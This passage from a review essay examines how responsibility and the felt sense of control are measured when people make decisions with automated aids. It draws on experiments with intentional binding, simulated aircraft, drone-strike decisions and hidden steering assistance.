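Douer and Meyer do not discuss the careful checker directly, but they offer something like a reply in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), where they explain that a share of zero means the same outcomes would have occurred without the person. That is true of the doctor with the perfect program. But nobody knew in advance that the program was perfect, and the hospital employed the doctor in case it was not. We cannot tell from a record without errors whether the doctor would have caught one, which is what we would need to ask under the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

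The same paper adds two measures for judging a single event. It opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. But fraud detection systems raise many false alarms, so ignoring a warning can be reasonable. An average over many decisions cannot show whether ignoring a particular warning was reasonable.

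One of the new measures estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. In an example from the paper, 20% of cases are genuine. The alarm sounds, which by itself gives a 72% probability that the case is genuine. The operator's own evidence by itself gives 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to 1% than to 72%, so the operator supplied 79% of the information by this measure.

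The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator could know and how much harm each kind of error would do. Dismissing the alarm was entirely reasonable, even though there was an 8% chance that it was real.

The information measure gives the careful doctor more credit. If the doctor's own findings and the program's advice support the same conclusion equally strongly, the doctor's share is 50%, and the colleague who looked at nothing gets zero. But to tell them apart, an investigator has to reconstruct what each of them saw. The measure also assumes that people use their evidence perfectly, so a doctor who had the findings on the screen and ignored them gets the same share as one who used them.

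The reasonableness measure would not identify the careless colleague, because following a good program without looking can be the best choice for someone who has no other information. The colleague is at fault for not having looked, which is a matter of duty. Douer and Meyer hope that their numbers will protect operators from blame for a machine's failures. They may do that for an operator who could not check, but a low share of responsibility is a poor excuse for one whose job was to check.

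### Less time to look

Douer and Meyer's model does not include time, and they did not impose time pressure in these experiments. In the first two, each rectangle was on the screen for 30 seconds. Any conclusion about hurried people is therefore an inference from the model. If a deadline made people's own information less reliable, their sensitivity would fall, and so would their ideal share.

Going by the figures from the first experiment, the ideal share of responsibility is 47% for a person who is right 87% of the time and works with an equally good light. If time pressure cut the person's accuracy to 69%, the ideal share would drop to 12%. With the poor light, the same loss of accuracy would lower the ideal share only from 87% to 69%.

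It is less clear what hurried people would actually do. The measured shares for the same two pairings with the good light were 60% and 46%, so students with a worse view of the evidence made decisions themselves that they should have left to the light. Hurried operators might do the same and make more mistakes. They might instead stop looking and copy the machine, which would bring their share to zero. Or they might press buttons almost at random, which would raise their measured share while reducing their real control.

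The closest published analysis is theoretical. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modelled decisions during which conditions change. They found that a person's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in their ability to detect things, "due to fatigue or other factors", and they call the result a "Responsibility Cliff". Time pressure could be one of those factors, but they did not test it on people.

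The officers in the Brussels drone experiment felt only slightly less responsible with 4 seconds to decide than with 15. If the shorter limit made their own reading of the scenarios much less reliable, their ideal share would have fallen far more than their felt responsibility did. The researchers could check part of this by calculating the measured share under each time limit from the AI's recommendations and the officers' choices. They would have to separate the easy scenarios from the hard ones, because an officer and a good adviser would agree on the easy ones at any speed.

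## Ratings of control compared with timing judgements and with performance

Douer and Meyer's formula measures what a person contributed to a decision, but not how much control the person felt. In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Some psychologists measure it through a small timing error. People who cause an event tend to judge that it followed their action sooner than it did. If this error grows and shrinks with felt control, an engineer could use it to find out whether operators feel in control without asking them.

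Salatino and colleagues, who ran the Brussels drone experiments, consider timing judgements better than asking people directly, because people may adjust their ratings of responsibility to make a good impression. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) describes a practical reason to measure the sense of agency, which is the proposal that operators struggle to take over from failed automation partly because they have lost it.

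### An error of a few hundredths of a second

Experiments on intentional binding, an error in judging time, often use a clock. Participants watch a hand sweep round a dial, press a key when they like and hear a tone a moment later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed, or when the tone came. They judge the press to be later than when no tone follows it, and the tone to be earlier than when no press comes before it. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras of University College London first reported the error in 2002, as NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) recounts. In other experiments, people estimate the interval between press and tone, or reproduce it by holding down a key.

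Suppose a lamp lights up 500 milliseconds after a key press. A participant estimates the delay at 420 milliseconds after pressing the key themselves, and at 470 when the experimenter pushes their finger down onto it. The binding is the 50-millisecond difference between the two estimates. The other 30 milliseconds of error would have occurred anyway, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, complain that some researchers skip this subtraction and call the whole 80-millisecond error binding.

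### Taking over the cockpit step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the timing error to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane on a fixed route. When another plane blocked the way, the computer marked it with a red circle, and the supervised plane had to change course. The participant and the computer shared this work in four different ways.

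| Who chose the new heading | Who dialled it in | Who pressed the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person |
| Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Computer |

A green light and a sound marked when the new heading took effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, the screen showed whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay. After nine trials with one arrangement, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

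The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed, indicating weaker binding, and the lower participants rated their control. Each step up in automation made a reliable difference to both measures. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings across the four arrangements, and the average correlation was −0.84.

That correlation rests on only four points per person, and any two measures that change steadily as automation increases will correlate strongly. It shows that both measures respond to automation, but not that timing error differs between a confident operator and a doubtful one doing the same job. In their ratings, participants may also have been reporting who had done the work, which they could see on the screen.

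The first three arrangements are the most useful to compare because everyone finished by pressing the same button and judged the same kind of interval. The delay still seemed longer when the computer had chosen or dialled in the heading, though only at the two longer delays, so the button press alone cannot explain the result.

Berberian and colleagues do not report how many conflicts participants resolved under each arrangement. They leave testing whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance to future research.

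### Does the error need an intention?

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, argue that many experiments compared people who acted with people who only watched, so any difference might come from moving rather than from feeling in control. They ran two experiments with 40 participants each. In the first, people either pressed a key to turn a symbol yellow or watched a symbol appear and turn yellow by itself. Participants underestimated the delay before the colour change by 149 milliseconds when they pressed the key and by 79 when they watched. This larger underestimate after acting is the usual binding effect.

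In the second experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the press turned a white symbol yellow, as before. In the other, the symbol had been changing colour at random and changed once more after the press, so the change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the colour change only in the first condition, but they underestimated the delay by about the same amount in both, 131 and 143 milliseconds. A further analysis favoured no effect over an effect of the usual size by about 7 to 1, although the two conditions differed at the shortest delay.

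This is strong evidence that the timing error and felt responsibility do not always go together, but it does not show what the error measures. In both conditions the key press triggered the final change, after which the symbols stayed still. The participants' time judgements may have reflected this causal link, even though they did not give themselves credit for it.

Critics think the error arises because people perceive two events as closer together in time when they believe one caused the other, whether or not anyone intended it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) uses this view to explain a finding that once seemed to prove that intention matters. When researchers make a finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the twitch and the tone that follows seem further apart than they are. The twitch is unintended, but people also don't expect it to cause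 a tone.

The experiments that separate intention from causation disagree:

- Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found, as Gutzeit and colleagues report, that people in virtual reality underestimated the delay as much after watching a recorded key press as after making one.
- Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated that study and found more compression when people acted than when they did not. FORRT's *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, therefore lists the original result as one that failed to replicate.
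- Kong and colleagues describe their own virtual-reality experiment, in which participants pressed a key, had their finger pushed down onto it, or only saw an unlit bulb appear before it lit up. Both kinds of press produced binding compared with watching, and by about the same amount. The group had published the result as *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024).
- In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), people compressed the two longer delays more after passive movements than after their own.

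The last of these papers concludes that its participants did not experience an implicit sense of agency. This assumes that the timing error is a valid measure of that sense. People who had just moved deliberately and seen the result probably did feel that they had caused it. The simpler explanation is that the timing error did not capture this feeling.

Defenders of the timing measure have two replies. The first is that acting on purpose may be a special case of causing something, so the timing error could still track agency as long as nothing else about the causal link changes. The second, from *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of research on memory and agency by Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026), is that timing may reflect an automatic feeling of agency, and ratings a later judgement that also draws on beliefs and context, so the two can differ without either being wrong.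 This is reasonable, but it would let defenders explain away almost any contrary evidence. Kong and colleagues add that a measure does not capture unconscious agency merely because it avoids asking about agency.

Other results make it hard to use one measure in place of the other. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found that the direct and indirect measures did not vary together. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024), the size of people's timing error was not reliably related to their scores on an agency questionnaire in either the patients or the comparison group.

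This suggests a different interpretation of the aircraft experiment. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) had already taken the result to show that automation weakens people's perception of the link between an action and its effect. Someone who chose the heading may see "resolved" as the result of their own command, while someone who only pressed the button may see it as the computer's. Attention could also matter, since Gutzeit and colleagues mention a theory that intervals seem shorter during demanding tasks because people attend less to the passing of time, and a person who has just worked out a heading may still be thinking about it.

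### Cadets whose timing did not change

The 31 Belgian cadets who decided on drone strikes with three amounts of computer help rated their responsibility and also estimated the delay between each decision and a tone that followed it by 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. As the computer did more, their responsibility ratings fell steeply, but their time estimates hardly changed.

Salatino and colleagues had expected both measures to fall, as they did in Berberian and colleagues' aircraft experiment. Two differences in design may explain why only one did. The cadets made and confirmed every decision themselves, whatever help they had, whereas the computer in the aircraft experiment took over parts of the job. Two of the cadets' three delays were also shorter than 750 milliseconds, a delay at which Berberian and colleagues found no effect of automation, and the third was only 50 milliseconds longer.

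The cadets underestimated the delay by an average of 119 milliseconds in the morally hard cases and about 146 in the easy ones. Salatino and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because earlier work suggested that moral stakes strengthen the sense of agency. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the cadets felt less agency over their hardest decisions. But the hard cases also took about twice as long to decide, so tiredness or distraction could have changed how the cadets judged time.

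Performance did not follow the ratings of responsibility either. Across all scenarios, the cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94.1% of the time with only the danger zone marked, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with a recommendation. Felt responsibility was 25 points lower with a recommendation than with only the danger zone marked, but the quality of the decisions did not differ reliably.

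### Help that feels like skill

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) hid the computer's help from participants, whereas people in Berberian's experiment could see what the computer had taken over. Seventeen students in Tokyo steered a moving dot into a square as fast as they could, using one key to turn it left and another to turn it right. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the longer delays made it easy to oversteer.

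In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored any command that would have turned it away. It discarded 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much they had felt in control of the dot.

With the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster and felt more in control when the computer was discarding their mistakes. With the shortest delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings of control, although the computer discarded nearly a third of their commands. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect on the dot. The experimenters had warned everybody that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but had not mentioned the help.

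Wen and colleagues conclude that when people cannot easily match each command with its effect, they infer their control from how well they are doing. But performance does not fully explain how much control people feel. Students with help and a 400-millisecond delay did about as well as students with no help and a 100-millisecond delay, but felt less in control. In the statistical model, delay affected the ratings of control nearly three times as much as help did.

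In the model, better performance also accounts for the whole effect of the help. The reported fit is perfect, but a model this small would fit almost any data from the experiment. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish that performance caused the ratings, because they measured both without directly controlling either.

In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot that responded with a delay past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success, so successful and failed trials were almost identical to steer. People still reported more control over the dot after a success, so a result that depended largely on luck changed how they judged their earlier steering.

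In most of the experiments on urgent decisions, people knew the outcome before they rated their control, so their ratings may partly reflect how well things turned out. This would fit the Delft drivers, who reported more control after late rescues. It fits the triage volunteers less well, because their ratings stayed level across designs that saved different numbers of patients.

Wen's students had less control over the dot's movements, since the computer carried out only part of what they ordered. But if control means being able to bring about the effect one wants, as in the NATO definition, they arguably had more, because they all wanted the dot in the square and the help got it there sooner. This depends on the computer steering towards the students' goal. If it had been steering towards the wrong corner, a student who felt skilful would have had little reason to suspect it. A triage program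 that silently corrected a doctor's entries could produce the same confidence, and nobody would notice the corrections until they were wrong.

People can feel in control even when they know they are being helped. According to Salatino and colleagues, Coyle and colleagues (2012) found that people kept their sense of control when a computer helped them point and click, up to a certain amount of assistance. Wen and colleagues describe a computer game by Metcalfe and Greene in which looser rules counted near misses as hits. Players felt more in control when they scored better, even when they knew that the looser rules were the reason.

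### Busy minds and hurried ones

None of these experiments imposed a tight deadline. The nearest substitute is mental load, which researchers create by having people remember something while they act. Hon, Poh and Soon (2013) had 24 students keep either two or six consonants in mind while they did a task and judged whether they had caused its effects. According to Nezu and colleagues, the students reported less agency with six consonants. One explanation is that people need spare mental capacity to predict what an action will do and compare that prediction with the result.

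Memory load can have a small effect on ratings of control. *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency*, a 2016 follow-up by Wen's group, combined a memory task with the moving dot. The average rating of control was 5.63 under low load and 5.43 under high load. Increasing the delay in the dot's response from 100 to 700 milliseconds lowered the rating from 6.91 to 3.97, a drop about fifteen times as large. Load mattered mostly when people had no set destination for the dot.

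The contrast suggests that a slow machine may reduce an operator's felt control far more than a high mental load does. It also gives some support to van der Waa and colleagues' idea that people feel less control when its effects take longer to appear, although they were referring to instructions given before a shift, not to delays of a fraction of a second.

In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, however, Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues (2020) were surprised to find that people reported more agency on trials that demanded more mental effort. Effort spent on the task itself may make the result feel earned, while holding letters in memory is only a distraction. Someone choosing between two patients under pressure is putting effort into the task itself, but may also be distracted by the queue.

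Mental load can move ratings and indirect measures in different directions. In *Cognitive load dissociates explicit and implicit measures of body ownership and agency* (Qu, Ma and Hommel, 2021), 42 people moved a virtual hand that followed their own either at once or three seconds late, while they remembered two or eight letters. With eight letters, the ratings depended more on whether the virtual hand moved in time with the real one, but the indirect measures, including binding, gave weaker signs of agency. Howard and colleagues (2016) also found weaker binding under load, according to Nezu and colleagues. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that demanding tasks simply make delays seem shorter, because load should then have strengthened binding.

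*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (2021) examined automation and workload together. Participants triggered a sound when they liked, triggered it after an alert, or heard the computer trigger it, under low and high workload. Salatino and colleagues cite the study as evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency and that workload may weaken it further.

Memory load is only a partial substitute for time pressure. Both reduce how much thought people can give each decision, so the memory experiments make it plausible that hurried people feel slightly less control, in line with the small drop in responsibility among the Brussels officers. But people with a deadline can change how they work, while people asked to remember six letters have to keep them in mind. The health professionals in the triage study stopped reading explanations, and people who stop checking may find the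 task manageable again and feel in charge of it.

Unlike memorising letters, a deadline with lives at stake is also stressful. Nezu and colleagues cite evidence that acute stress lowers both ratings and indirect measures of agency. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Edwards (2025) instead found stronger binding at a delay of 700 milliseconds in people who had just been through a standard stress test, and suggested that the body's fight-or-flight response might boost the sense of agency. If so, stress and being busy could change an operator's felt control in opposite directions during the same emergency.
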